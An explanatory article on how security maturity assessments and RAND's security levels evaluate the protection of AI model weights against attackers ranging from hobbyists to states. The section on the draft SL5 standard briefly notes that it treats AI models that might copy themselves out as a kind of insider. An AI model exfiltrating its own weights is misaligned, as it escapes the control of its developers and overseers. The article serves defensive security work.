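# How security maturity assessments evaluate the protection of model weights and other high-value digital assets

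## What a security maturity assessment is, and why model weights are hard to protect

A security maturity assessment is a structured review that rates how fully and consistently an organisation follows the practices that keep its systems and data safe. A reviewer works through a long list of questions, such as whether the organisation knows which machines it owns, whether and how soon it removes a leaver's access, and who can copy the most valuable files and who has to agree first. The resulting profile rates each area of security on a short ordered scale and lists whatever is missing. Executives use it to decide where to spend money, security staff use it to plan their work, and customers sometimes want to see it before they trust a supplier.

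Maturity assessments began with military software and later spread to electricity grids. Companies that train large AI models now face similar questions about their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards.

### Practices, domains and levels

A security maturity assessment is based on a maturity model, a catalogue of good practice arranged in steps from basic to advanced. The US Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model (C2M2)* is a convenient one for learning the vocabulary, because it is public and organisations well outside the energy industry use it. It dates from 2012 and, according to the Department, contains more than 350 practices. A practice is one activity an organisation might carry out, and it is the smallest thing a reviewer scores. Related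 practices form a domain, and C2M2 has ten domains, including access management, incident response, third-party risk and workforce.

The rating for a domain is its maturity level, which in C2M2 runs from 0 to 3. At level 0, nobody performs the practices. At level 1, people perform the basic ones, perhaps in an improvised way. Level 2 requires written procedures and adequate resources. Level 3 adds policies, named people who answer for the work, staff with the right skills, and some tracking of effectiveness. The activities also become more demanding at higher levels. Each domain has its own level, so a company can be at level 3 for access management and level 1 for its suppliers. The department suggests that an organisation choose a target for each domain, which doesn't have to be level 3.

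The same questions can be answered and scored in different ways. In a self-assessment, the organisation answers and scores them itself. The US Department of Energy says most organisations can complete a C2M2 self-assessment in one day. Over eight working hours, that is less than a minute and a half per practice, which leaves little time to look at evidence. In a facilitated review, an outside adviser leads the discussion but still relies mainly on what staff say. The department offers these reviews free to US energy organisations and says it never collects the results. In an independent assessment, an outsider checks the evidence and decides the rating.

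### From software contracts to security

*How to Be a Better Consumer of Security Maturity Models* (Allen and Mehravari, 2014) traces the idea to a grid in Philip Crosby's book on quality management, *Quality Is Free*. The grid described what a company looks like at successive stages of taking quality seriously. The US Air Force later needed a way to measure the capabilities of its software contractors, and Watts Humphrey, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, developed Crosby's grid into what became the Capability Maturity Model for software.

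Humphrey (1987), in *Characterizing the Software Process*, set out five levels: initial, repeatable, defined, managed and optimized. His reasoning came from statistical process control in factories. A team that repeats its work in roughly the same way will get roughly the same result, and only then can it improve the result by improving the method. A team at the initial level may have formal procedures, but nothing makes anyone follow them. Humphrey's test was to watch the team in a crisis. If it drops its procedures and goes back to just writing and testing code, it is probably at the initial level. He reported preliminary trials on some 35 projects in ten organisations, and thought the levels described the findings reasonably well. He also warned that such data would become less reliable once managers used them to judge individuals or teams, since few people report dependably on their own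 performance.

Humphrey wanted to predict cost, schedule and quality, and his framework doesn't account for anyone trying to make the software fail. Later security models adopted his scale, even though security work has to deal with attackers.

An early descendant was ISO/IEC's *Systems Security Engineering — Capability Maturity Model (SSE-CMM)* (2002), an international standard that applied the scale to security engineering, from practices performed informally up to practices continuously improved. It was a response to a market in which some security products went through long, expensive evaluations and often arrived after the need for them had passed, while others were not evaluated at all and buyers had only the seller's word. Rating the seller's engineering process offered some assurance between these two extremes, and ISO/IEC meant it for firms improving themselves as well as for certifiers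 and customers.

The Software Engineering Institute also built a broader scheme, the CERT Resilience Management Model, with 26 areas that include staff training and disaster recovery. C2M2 and the Cyber Resilience Review for critical infrastructure are both derived from it, according to *Understanding & Improving Cyber-security Capabilities in Critical Infrastructure*, the outline of a presentation at the US Energy Association.

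Maturity models of this kind came late to machine learning. Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2023) proposed one in *MLSMM*, a short workshop paper, with 19 practices and three levels for each. They left validation with companies for later. One of the practices is model hardening, which means training a model in ways that make it harder to attack. A company reaches level 1 when it does some hardening ad hoc, level 2 when hardening is standard for every model, and level 3 when it is part of training by design. These levels resemble Humphrey's, and they measure how regularly the company hardens its models, not how much harder the models become to attack.

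### Doing it, keeping it up, and stopping an attacker

People often confuse three questions about a security practice: whether the organisation follows it, whether the organisation will keep following it when staff leave or a deadline is close, and whether the practice would stop a particular attacker.

Allen and Mehravari illustrate the difference between the first two with a progression of log-in methods, from simple passwords through strong passwords, password changes every 60 days and two-factor authentication to three-factor authentication. Each step is more secure, but a company can reach the last one and still have a poor process behind it. For example, nobody may own the system, or exemptions from two years ago may still be open. Allen and Mehravari call a process institutionalised when it has become part of how the organisation works, which makes people more likely to follow it under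 stress. C2M2 assesses both how well an activity is done and how well it is managed, and reports the two together as one level.

The third question is easiest to see with a single control, the rule that two people must agree before anyone can access the weights. *Frontier Model Security* (2023), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the general design. Nobody has standing access to critical systems, and an employee who needs access asks a coworker for time-limited access and gives a business reason. Anthropic wrote at the time that it was still implementing this. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that interviewed 32 experts for a study of weight theft, recommends a stricter version for full copies of the weights, in which several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, approve each copy.

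Suppose a developer requires a second person to approve every request to copy the weights. A reviewer checks last month's requests and finds that a second person approved each one, so the company is following its rule.

The reviewer then asks what happens when the production system fails at night and the only other approver can't be reached. If the engineer on call has an emergency password and uses it most weeks, the practice is fragile and resembles the pattern Humphrey described. If the company has a rota of trained approvers, a written policy, an owner for the practice, and someone who reads the approval log each month, it is managing the practice, which would rate higher under C2M2.

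A disgruntled engineer acting alone would probably have trouble, since he needs a colleague's agreement. But an intruder who has stolen two employees' accounts can approve his own request, and the log will look normal. Another intruder might find a second copy of the weights on a research server where the rule does not apply. RAND is concerned about such ways around a control. It also asks for two approvals on changes to security-critical code, and calls it critical that nobody can bypass them through a "force submit" button, by opening files directly or by exploiting a known flaw. It adds that many existing workflows, including popular tools for debugging and for studying how models work, give their users full access to the weights.

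An organisation with a low maturity level can also be hard to steal from. For example, a start-up's two founders might personally approve any copying of the model weights and keep the only copy on a machine with no network connection. The start-up would have a low maturity level because it has no policy document or training programme, but some quite capable attackers would still fail to steal the weights.

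A maturity level therefore mostly answers the first two questions. Allen and Mehravari caution that it can give false confidence, since a robust process may do nothing to improve how an organisation handles malware. To answer the third question, someone first has to name the attacker. RAND does so with its five Security Levels, each defined by the attackers a system should be able to thwart. It offers the measures listed under each level as a rough calibration and says they are not a compliance standard. RAND is cautious partly because there are so many ways in. It counts 38, from unpatched software to bribery, and holds that spending more against one kind does not make up for a gap in another.

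### Why weights are an unusual asset

Theft is a concern only while the developer keeps the weights private. Some developers release open-weight models, which RUSI (2026), a British defence and security institute, defines as models whose weights anyone can download and then run, adjust or inspect. Guarding particular copies of a public model is pointless, so RAND excludes such models from its study.

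A private model's weights are the product of its developer's investment in computing, data and research. For the computing alone, RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A competitor would need all three to reproduce the weights, but someone who steals them needs only the model's architecture (the design that specifies how the weights are used) and enough computing power to run it. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves, and RAND in 2024 put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words of text.

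Developers get value from model weights by using them, whereas many other organisations can lock their valuable secrets away and rarely touch them. RAND lists five settings in which a developer may have to protect weights: training, research on the trained model, the company's own internal use, the public service that answers customers over the internet, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. Each setting has its own staff and software. Customers expect the public service to be available all the time, so the developer cannot simply disconnect the machines that hold the weights.

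RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls drastically, perhaps to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's proposal for defending against criminal groups and insiders sets a different limit for each kind of access. Up to 100 people could run code next to the weights with limits on the output, 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 could make copies.

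Size is the one property of model weights that helps the defender. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture, but the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) can fill a terabyte or more, and a transfer that large is easier to notice or slow down. In one of RAND's examples, at most 50 approved researchers have accounts, each limited to one gigabyte of output a month. Extracting a one-terabyte model would take a thousand months through one account, or 20 months through all 50. But a compressed copy still works fairly well, and part of a model may be dangerous without the rest, so RAND advises defenders to assume that the useful size is a tenth of the file or less. At a tenth, an attacker controlling all 50 accounts would need two months. RAND also suggests limiting total output to 1 per cent of the weights a year, which would extend the same theft to ten years.

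Theft of weights can also go unnoticed. For its article *AI Weights*, SecurityWeek interviewed Sella Nevo of RAND and Dan Lahav of the company Pattern Labs, who co-wrote the RAND study. The article notes that advanced attackers can enter, copy the file and leave without altering the original. The model then keeps serving customers as before, so a developer that has never detected a theft may have either excellent defences or poor monitoring.

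Developers cannot take back model weights once someone has stolen a copy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) cites Meta's LLaMA-1 as a prominent case of weights that became widely available without the developer's consent. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. Maturity models developed for other industries are an awkward fit for this kind of loss. C2M2's incident domain covers recovery and keeping operations going during an attack. This suits a power company, because the damage stops growing once engineers restore the supply. After a theft of weights, the response team can only fix the vulnerability and protect the next model.

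## Which attackers the protection must withstand

Nobody can take back stolen weights, so a developer has to decide in advance which attackers it intends to stop. That decision sets the target for an assessment. The reviewer first names the asset, such as the weights of one unreleased model, and defines the scope, meaning the systems, sites, people and suppliers that the assessment covers. Next, the reviewer chooses an attacker, such as a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence agency. The reviewer then works out which measures the developer needs and checks whether it has them.

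A general maturity model such as C2M2 uses the same list of practices whoever the attacker is. RAND instead made a separate list for each of five grades of attacker, and two later schemes build on its work, one for research know-how and one for the highest grade of protection. RAND leaves organizations to decide which grade of attacker to defend against. It thinks the choice depends on what the AI model can do, whether those capabilities threaten national security, and whether people can get comparable capabilities elsewhere.

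### Five sizes of operation

RAND grades attackers' operations, rather than the organisations behind them, on five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. A capable hacking group therefore counts as OC2 when it attacks at random or without much interest, and higher when it wants something badly. This means a developer has to estimate how much its weights are worth to the attacker as well as how skilled the attacker is. The table follows RAND's definitions, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, reprinted unchanged.

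| Grade | People and time | Budget for the operation | What they start with | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
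| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

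Each grade includes everything the grades below it can do. The examples are only illustrations, and the definition takes precedence where the two conflict.

OC3 is unusual because it covers both a single unhappy researcher and a gang of ten outsiders with a million dollars. The researcher has far less money and expertise but already has access to sensitive systems. RAND groups them because defending against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap. Its list of protections for this grade combines both sets, so it includes measures against a company's own staff even if the company is worried only about gangs.

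Budgets can also mislead, particularly for states, because a state that already has a tool can use it against many targets. RAND points out that each further use costs much less than the first. So even if a way of breaking into a popular browser costs an estimated $500,000 to buy or develop, a state that has it might still use it against a single company.

The table also dates from 2024 and measures attackers in people and dollars. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for a national programme by Nevo, the RAND study's first author, predicts that AI models will strengthen attackers with fewer resources. If AI agents take over work that ten professionals did in 2024, an attacker with an OC2 budget will have some of the capabilities listed under OC3. An assessor would then have to regrade the attacker even though the developer's systems had not changed.

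### From routes of attack to a list of measures

RAND next asked how an operation might get at the weights. It sorted its 38 attack vectors, or routes, into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code on the developer's machines
- misusing existing accounts and passwords
- defeating the access control system
- getting around that system altogether, for instance through a less secure copy
- routes specific to AI, such as imitating a model through its public service
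- gaining unusual access to data or networks, including eavesdropping
- reaching the machines physically
- going through suppliers
- recruiting, pressing or planting people

RAND usually listed an attack route when it found evidence that someone had used it successfully against a real system. Without such evidence, a route could still qualify if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely, or if several experts testified to real cases that remain secret.

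The experts then estimated how feasible each route was for each grade of attacker, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND showed them the draft scores, asked for corrections, and brought experts together in workshops to debate them. Each published score is RAND's rounded judgement of where opinion centred, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of scores and RAND could not take a strict average. RAND also overruled experts when the evidence contradicted their claims, such as when someone called a route infeasible for a group that had already used it. Most experts commented on fewer than half the routes, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong, so some scores may rest on few opinions.

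A score estimates the likelihood that one operation, run by the most capable actor in its grade, could and would use the route successfully. The hypothetical target is an average technology company with only widely available protections. An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if stealing them would take further steps. A developer's risk is higher than the score if it attracts many operations, and lower if its defences are better than the average company's.

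RAND then used the scores to place the protective measures, assigning those against each route to the lowest Security Level whose attacker scored above 1 for it. To take invented scores, if password theft scored 3 for OC1, protection against it would begin at Security Level 1 (SL1). If eavesdropping on cables scored 1 for OC1, OC2 and OC3, then 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5, protection against it would begin at SL4 and remain at SL5. Eight of the 38 routes were, like eavesdropping in this example, likely infeasible for the first three grades and feasible for OC4 or OC5, and RAND suspects that many companies aren't thinking about them.

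The rule produced only a first draft of the lists. RAND then revised them through further rounds of consultation, without a formula, because measures interact and a careful defender wants a second barrier in case the first one fails. The method did not include hiring a team to attack a system built to one of the lists, so the lists rest on expert judgement and the record of past attacks.

The experts agreed most about digital break-ins and about attackers up to OC3. They disagreed more about physical entry, suppliers, spies and the leading states. On attack routes specific to AI, most agreed that nobody really knew. RAND also gives reasons to think the scores are too low. One is that capable attackers probably have techniques that no outside expert has heard of.

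### The five Security Levels

Each Security Level corresponds to the operational capacity with the same number and has a benchmark, a list of measures that RAND estimates to be the minimum for that level. The lists are cumulative.

Security at SL1 can likely stop amateurs. Its benchmark is ordinary office security, such as a second proof of identity at log-in, a record of who used sensitive files, and basic training for new employees. RAND advises companies at this level to buy established products, since in-house ones are more likely to add weaknesses than remove them.

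SL2 can likely stop most opportunistic professionals. The developer keeps the weights only on servers, logs every sensitive interaction with them, and has outsiders review its security. SL2 emphasizes applying basic security measures everywhere. It does not include insiders among the attackers it must withstand, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a system at this level.

At SL3, the protection must withstand criminal syndicates and insiders. Authorised staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and the developer runs a programme to spot employees who may become a threat. An elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the system's design tests the defences by trying to break in. The developer has two independent layers of security, so that one failure does not expose the weights.

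SL4 can likely thwart most standard operations by leading state agencies. At this level, RAND no longer trusts ordinary software to enforce the critical rules. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, and the developer uses confidential computing, in which the chip keeps the weights protected even while it works on them. SL4 also has four independent layers of protection.

RAND defines SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the most capable states. Except for copies in production use, the weights stay on a completely isolated network behind eight independent security layers, and anyone who approaches them is under constant supervision. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could achieve SL5 yet and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. It also said that protecting models that interact with the internet against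 the most capable attackers was not feasible.

Comparing its security with a RAND benchmark can show a developer that it consistently falls short of what experts expect at that level, and can suggest what to do next. Matching the benchmark does not certify that the weights are safe from the corresponding attacker, because one missed route may be enough for a theft. A different set of measures may also work equally well. RAND mostly assumes that a foreign state steals the weights in secret. It thinks protecting them will be much harder for a developer whose own government uses its power against companies at home.

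### The same number on two scales

Level 3 on C2M2's maturity scale and SL3 on RAND's scale measure very different things. The maturity level describes a company's habits, while SL3 is a prediction that a criminal gang or a disgruntled employee will probably fail to steal the weights.

A maturity rating and a Security Level claim can be wrong for different reasons. If the reviewer finds that nobody has read the access policy for two years, the maturity rating is wrong, even if nobody has ever tried to steal the weights. If a criminal group of ten copies the weights by a route the company never considered, the company's claim to SL3 is in serious doubt, however good its records are. Because attackers can improve, a company that changes nothing may also lose its Security Level while keeping its maturity level. This could happen when a technique that only states could afford becomes cheap enough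 for criminals.

RAND's benchmarks for security levels 1 to 4 (SL1 to SL4) each include a rating from the Zero Trust Maturity Model, published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. "Zero trust" means that a system checks every user and device, including those already inside the company's network. RAND asks for the model's Traditional stage at SL1, Initial at SL2, Advanced at SL3 and Optimal, the highest, at SL4. A company at the Optimal stage has therefore met only one of the many SL4 benchmarks. Maturity still matters, because RAND also advises developers to have mature and effective versions of one level's controls before they spend heavily on the next.

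RAND chose concrete lists knowing that a fixed list can draw attention away from weaknesses peculiar to one company. General security frameworks have moved towards letting each organisation define its own requirements, which suits firms that would bear most of the loss themselves. RAND worries that developers given this freedom would reach very different ideas of what is enough, while the public would share the harm from a theft.

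### What happens when the scope is too small

Suppose a developer wants SL3 for a new model and asks for an assessment of its training cluster, the machines on which it built the model. The assessor reports SL3 because few employees can access the weights, the software makes them hard to copy, and a hired team tried for months to break in and failed.

The developer also rents servers from a cloud company, which runs the finished model for customers, and those servers hold complete copies of the weights. Nobody asked how many of the cloud company's administrators can reach the machines, or whether the company checks the people it hires. If its protections are at about SL1, a gang can ignore the training cluster and steal the weights from the cloud company. The report would still be accurate about the cluster, but the model would have only about SL1 protection. RAND makes the general point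 that thieves can still take the weights from a less secure copy when security is otherwise comprehensive. Averaging the two sites' levels would overstate the model's protection, because a thief needs only one copy.

The developer made its mistake at the first step, by naming a place as its asset. If it had named "the weights of this model, wherever they are", the assessor would have started with a list of copies. Besides the training cluster, the list might include backups, copies for researchers, the public service and machines at the partner's sites. Even a complete list would not cover attacks that need no copy of the weights. RAND's AI-specific attack routes include imitating or reconstructing a model through its ordinary public interface, so the scope has to cover that interface as well as the weights file.

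The simplest way to fix the problem in the example is to assess the partner too. RAND's SL2 benchmark includes a review of suppliers' security, and at SL3 the supply chain's security must be commensurate with the developer's own. To assess the partner, the developer needs a contract that requires the partner to share evidence of its security. Alternatively, the developer can reduce the number of copies, so that there are fewer locations an assessor could overlook. RAND lists centralising all copies on a limited number of monitored systems among its urgent priorities.

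The developer could also try to make the partner's copies useless to the partner's staff, which is part of the appeal of confidential computing. RAND's experts overwhelmingly regarded it as the next strategic step, though it was not ready for production use in mid-2024. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for RAND's highest level, still found gaps. In Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, the isolation of the AI chip's memory depends on the computer's main processor, and the makers of commercial chips exclude physical attacks from their threat models. That exclusion matters a good deal in this example because a cloud company's technicians can physically reach the machines.

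If the partner refuses to cooperate, the assessor can still write the exclusion next to the result, as in "SL3 for the training cluster; copies at the cloud partner not assessed". Readers would then at least know that the SL3 rating doesn't cover every copy of the model.

### Know-how that is not in one file

Assessors can draw a scope around weights because weights are files. But much of what a competitor would like to take from an AI developer is knowledge, such as a better way to train a model or clean data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these techniques algorithmic insights and extend RAND's scheme to them.

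Stolen weights give a thief one working model, while someone who learns a new training method can use it on every model they train afterwards, provided they have the computers, data and engineers. These methods are very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. But the same insight may exist in code, in an internal document and in the memories of the people who developed it. Some of the most important insights are short enough to explain in a conversation at a party, so limiting outgoing data does little to protect them.

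The procedure resembles that of the earlier study. Twenty experts took part in a workshop in May 2025, half in San Francisco and half in their own time. They judged whether each route was feasible for each grade of attacker and whether the defender could reduce the risk. The researchers converted the answers to a five-point scale, then compared the attackers' perceived strength with that of the defences to find where a level was too weak or unnecessarily strict. This gathers expert judgement of the defences themselves more systematically than the 2024 scores did, though the result is still opinion.

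The catalogue has 44 routes in the same nine categories. Six are new, including leaks through former employees, conversations that draw out information, and people reading a screen over a researcher's shoulder. The experts considered several routes, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems, feasible even for amateurs because they depend more on the defender's carelessness than on the attacker's skill.

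The report defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, and renames the older levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5. Both sets match the same five attackers. Each insight level builds on the corresponding weight level, mainly by adding compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it.

ISL1 adds little beyond better detection of intrusions. At ISL2, teams share sensitive research only with those who need it, and the developer follows a set procedure when someone leaves. ISL3 adds formal labels for sensitive documents, written lists of who belongs to each compartment, and a ban on personal devices for AI research. By ISL4, the developer has soundproofed rooms and strict rules on foreign travel, and a researcher needs a colleague present to open the most sensitive material. At ISL5, nobody works from home or in more than one of the top compartments, and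 the measures include living quarters on site.

These restrictions affect daily work far more than locking up a file does, because researchers make progress partly by talking to each other. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave it to each developer to decide whether protecting an insight justifies the restrictions, and some insights may do more good if the developer publishes them. They also allow a company to choose different levels for different assets, such as WSL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its methods. An assessment that reports a single level for the whole company would hide that choice.

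The experts readily agreed on ISL1 and ISL2. At higher levels, people from ordinary cybersecurity tended to question expensive physical measures such as shielded rooms, while people from the intelligence community mostly considered them essential against state attackers. A review team drawn entirely from one background may therefore find different gaps from a team drawn entirely from the other.

### A draft standard for the highest level

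RAND's SL5 benchmark is too general for an engineer to build from, and the SL5 Task Force is trying to turn it into specifications. The Task Force is a non-profit project founded in March 2025, with participants from AI companies, government and data centre operators. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put its protections into operation within six months of deciding to.

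The SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), by Thiergart and colleagues, is an overlay on SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. An overlay contains only what an organisation must add to or change in the catalogue, which is convenient for organisations that already use it. The standard is at version 0.1, a preliminary draft from March 2026. Its web edition, updated on 4 June, has 43 controls in ten families, including access control, personnel security and supply chain risk.

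The draft's 43 controls concentrate on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, hardware and staff vetting. The draft states that SL5 also needs many other controls, including most of those in existing high-security catalogues. A developer that met all 43 would have made the slow preparations for SL5 without reaching it, and an assessor could easily miss the difference.

The Task Force's standard also has a wider scope than RAND's 2024 study, which considered only theft of the weights. The standard covers research and software that would help someone build a comparable model, as well as the models' inputs and outputs. It addresses sabotage and disruption as well as theft. It treats AI models that might try to copy themselves out as a kind of insider, though this version contains no measures specific to them. Two assessments that both use the label SL5 can therefore examine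 different assets and threats.

The design shows how much the measures depend on the choice of attacker. Development and internal use happen on a network with no outside connection. Within it, the weights are kept in more isolated areas called Weight Enclaves, which run only approved and signed code. Each enclave occupies a single building. A physical limit on its outgoing connection should prevent anyone from removing the weights even if the other defences fail, and staff must carry any larger transfer on encrypted storage devices. These restrictions could make it impractical to train one model across several distant sites, which the draft lists as an open problem.

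The isolated network also narrows the standard's scope. The standard is mainly meant for a company whose AI systems do most of its research, so that internal use is worth more than sales to customers. A developer that also sold access to the same model over the internet would need to keep copies of the weights on connected machines, and the design would not cover those copies, just as it does not cover the cloud partner's copies in the earlier example.

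### Whether anyone can show that a level holds

A sceptic can object that nobody can demonstrate that a developer has the protection the higher security levels require. A developer can hire a team to imitate a criminal gang, but it cannot hire 1,000 specialists whose methods are years ahead of public knowledge and give them a billion dollars and several years to attack. It can't rely on experience either, since a successful theft may leave no trace. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

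Some experts RAND interviewed thought the SL3 benchmark would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Such wide disagreement makes it hard to treat the difference between SL4 and SL5 as a measurement.

Because full isolation is expensive and inconvenient, a company may settle for something weaker and declare it equivalent. RAND permits other routes to the same goal, so an assessor would have to judge the substitute without any way to test it. The SL5 benchmark includes both a completely isolated network and strict limits on that network's external connections, so assessors and companies could disagree about what "completely" means.

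The main reply to such criticism is that the security levels were never presented as guarantees. RAND defines SL1 to SL4 as levels that "can likely thwart" the attackers assigned to them, and its wording for SL5 is weaker still. RAND expects to have to correct the benchmarks, but argues that companies and governments need some common way to discuss how security measures relate to results. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues present their levels as conditional statements about which measures a company would probably need if it wanted to protect a given insight from a given attacker. Thiergart and colleagues list what they don't know, including whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and whether encryption can secure long-distance links against a state. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* adds whether suitable AI chips will be available in time.

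The reply is reasonable, but the caution in the definitions is quickly lost when they are restated. RAND's own summary of the scheme describes an SL5 system as "protected from" top-priority operations. The draft standard describes SL5 as plausibly thwarting such operations, while RAND's full definition covered only most of them. A board of directors or a customer may see only the level's number.

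The benchmarks are more convincing when they show that protection is inadequate than when they show that it is sufficient. An assessor has good reason to doubt a developer's claim to SL4 if the weights are on machines with no hardware limit on outgoing data. Finding every measure in place shows that the developer did what a group of experts recommended, which is weaker evidence that a state would fail to steal the weights. The evidence is stronger at SL1 and SL2, where the experts largely agreed and attacks are common enough for defenders to learn from them.

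## How a review is carried out, alone or with an adviser

Once an organisation has decided what it is protecting and from whom, someone has to find out what its staff actually do. The usual method is a long meeting in which a facilitator reads out questions and people from several departments agree on an answer to each one.

The US Cyber Resilience Review (CRR) is a convenient example because it came in two forms with the same questions and scoring. The Department of Homeland Security created it for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power plants, banks and hospitals. An operator could download the review and run it alone, or ask for a free six-hour session led by an adviser from the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The procedure below comes from CISA's *Cyber Resilience Review (CRR) Method Description and Self-Assessment User Guide* (2020).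 CISA stopped leading the sessions in 2026, but organisations can still run the review themselves with older software.

The CRR was not designed for AI companies, but an example can show how far it would help one. Suppose an AI developer uses it to review the protection of its model weights.

### Choosing the service

The CRR rates the protection of one "critical service" rather than a whole company. CISA defines a critical service as a set of activities whose disruption would severely affect the organisation's operations or business. A bank might choose mortgage application processing, and an airport might choose fuel management. The organisation then identifies which of its departments deliver the service and which people, information, technology and buildings they need, and answers all later questions about that service only.

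The developer in the example would do better to define its critical service as training, storing and running the model, which brings every copy of the weights into scope. It would probably think first of the public service that answers its customers, since an outage there is expensive. But a thief who copies the weights doesn't disrupt anything, and researchers may keep copies on a cluster that the public service doesn't need. The CRR's questions allow for the broader scope, since one of them is whether the organisation has set confidentiality requirements for each asset, but the CRR's definition of a critical service makes that choice less obvious.

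C2M2, the US Department of Energy's maturity model, has a looser rule that lets an organisation evaluate the whole enterprise or one "function", such as electricity distribution. The department advises choosing a part of the organisation that manages its security in a similar way throughout. Otherwise two groups of staff may give different answers to the same question, and a compromise between them will be less accurate. If this becomes clear only during the workshop, the facilitator can split the evaluation in two. The department's rule of thumb is to run the fewest evaluations that still give an accurate picture. A developer whose research cluster and public service have different administrators and rules would need at least two.

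### Choosing who attends

A senior person, the sponsor, decides to hold the review, appoints the facilitator and gets busy people to make time for it. The facilitator prepares the meeting, leads it and produces the report. In a self-assessment, the facilitator is typically accountable to the sponsor.

The other participants attend because they know how the work is done. Together they must cover all ten of the CRR's domains, though one person can cover several. CISA's fact sheet, *Cyber Resilience Review*, recommends a mix of business, operations, security, IT and maintenance staff, including the chief information security officer, a network administrator, an operations manager and someone who handles contracts with suppliers. C2M2's list of possible participants also includes human resources, internal audit, legal and facilities staff.

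Neither list includes researchers, because utilities and hospitals, unlike AI developers, don't have people who spend the day working directly with the organisation's most valuable file. An AI developer would have to add someone who knows which of the research teams' tools give full access to the weights, since the head of IT may not know this.

If another company performs some of the practices, the Department of Energy suggests that a representative of that company may need to attend the review. For a developer that rents servers, this could be an engineer from the cloud company.

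### Working through 299 questions

The CRR has 299 questions in ten domains. Of these, 169 concern specific practices, and the table shows how they are distributed.

| Domain | Subject | Specific practices |
|---|---|---|
| Asset management | What the service depends on, and who has access to it | 30 |
| Controls management | Choosing safeguards and checking that they work | 16 |
| Configuration and change management | Keeping changes to systems under control | 23 |
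| Vulnerability management | Finding and dealing with weaknesses | 15 |
| Incident management | Handling security incidents | 23 |
| Service continuity management | Keeping the service going through a disruption | 16 |
| Risk management | Identifying and handling risks | 13 |
| External dependencies management | Suppliers and other outside organisations | 14 |
| Training and awareness | What staff know and can do | 11 |
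| Situational awareness | Watching for threats and passing on what is learned | 8 |

The other 130 questions are the same 13 repeated for each domain. They cover how firmly the organisation has established its practices, for example whether it has a written policy, enough money, qualified staff and regular reviews by senior managers. In the situational awareness domain, these questions outnumber the domain-specific ones by 13 to 8, so the group will spend more time on how the organisation manages its threat monitoring than on the monitoring itself.

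The facilitator projects the first question, reads it out word for word and explains its purpose. The group answers "yes" if the organisation fully performs the activity, "incomplete" if it performs part of it, and "no" if it doesn't perform it at all. The answer has to describe what the organisation does on the day of the workshop, so plans, half-finished projects and lapsed activities don't count. For example, a disaster recovery plan that is too old to use is treated as if it did not exist. The facilitator records the group's answer and moves on to the next question.

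CISA allows six to eight hours for a self-assessment. A six-hour session without breaks leaves 72 seconds for each of the 299 questions, and some questions need four separate answers, one each for people, information, technology and facilities.

C2M2 workshops are similar, with four possible answers instead of three: fully, largely, partially or not implemented. The Department of Energy tells organisers to reserve at least eight hours, in one day or two half-day sessions. A virtual workshop is split into sessions of 60 to 90 minutes over a week or two. The department warns that it is harder to get everyone to attend every virtual session, so an answer may come from whoever is online. But people can look things up between sessions, which is difficult when one question quickly follows another.

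Several CRR practices bear directly on the theft of weights. The group has to say whether the company protects against data leaks, restricts removable storage devices, reviews its logs, gives staff only the access they need, and divides sensitive tasks between people. The answers don't show how strong the protection is. For example, a developer with a filter on outgoing email might answer "yes" to the question about data leaks, and so might a developer whose hardware physically limits how fast data can leave, as RAND asks at SL4.

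### Settling disagreements

Suppose the next question is whether the developer reviews access rights to find people who have more access than they need. The head of IT says yes, every quarter. A research engineer says that nobody has reviewed the research cluster since it opened. The facilitator reminds them that the agreed scope includes the cluster and that "yes" means the developer performs the activity fully, so they settle on "incomplete".

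Facilitators of the CRR and C2M2 may not supply the answers. Their job is to explain each question, bring quieter people into the discussion and work out what any disagreement is about. Often it is about a word, and the usual advice is to focus on the question's intent instead of its exact phrasing. If a group using C2M2 still can't agree, it can put the question on a list to revisit later.

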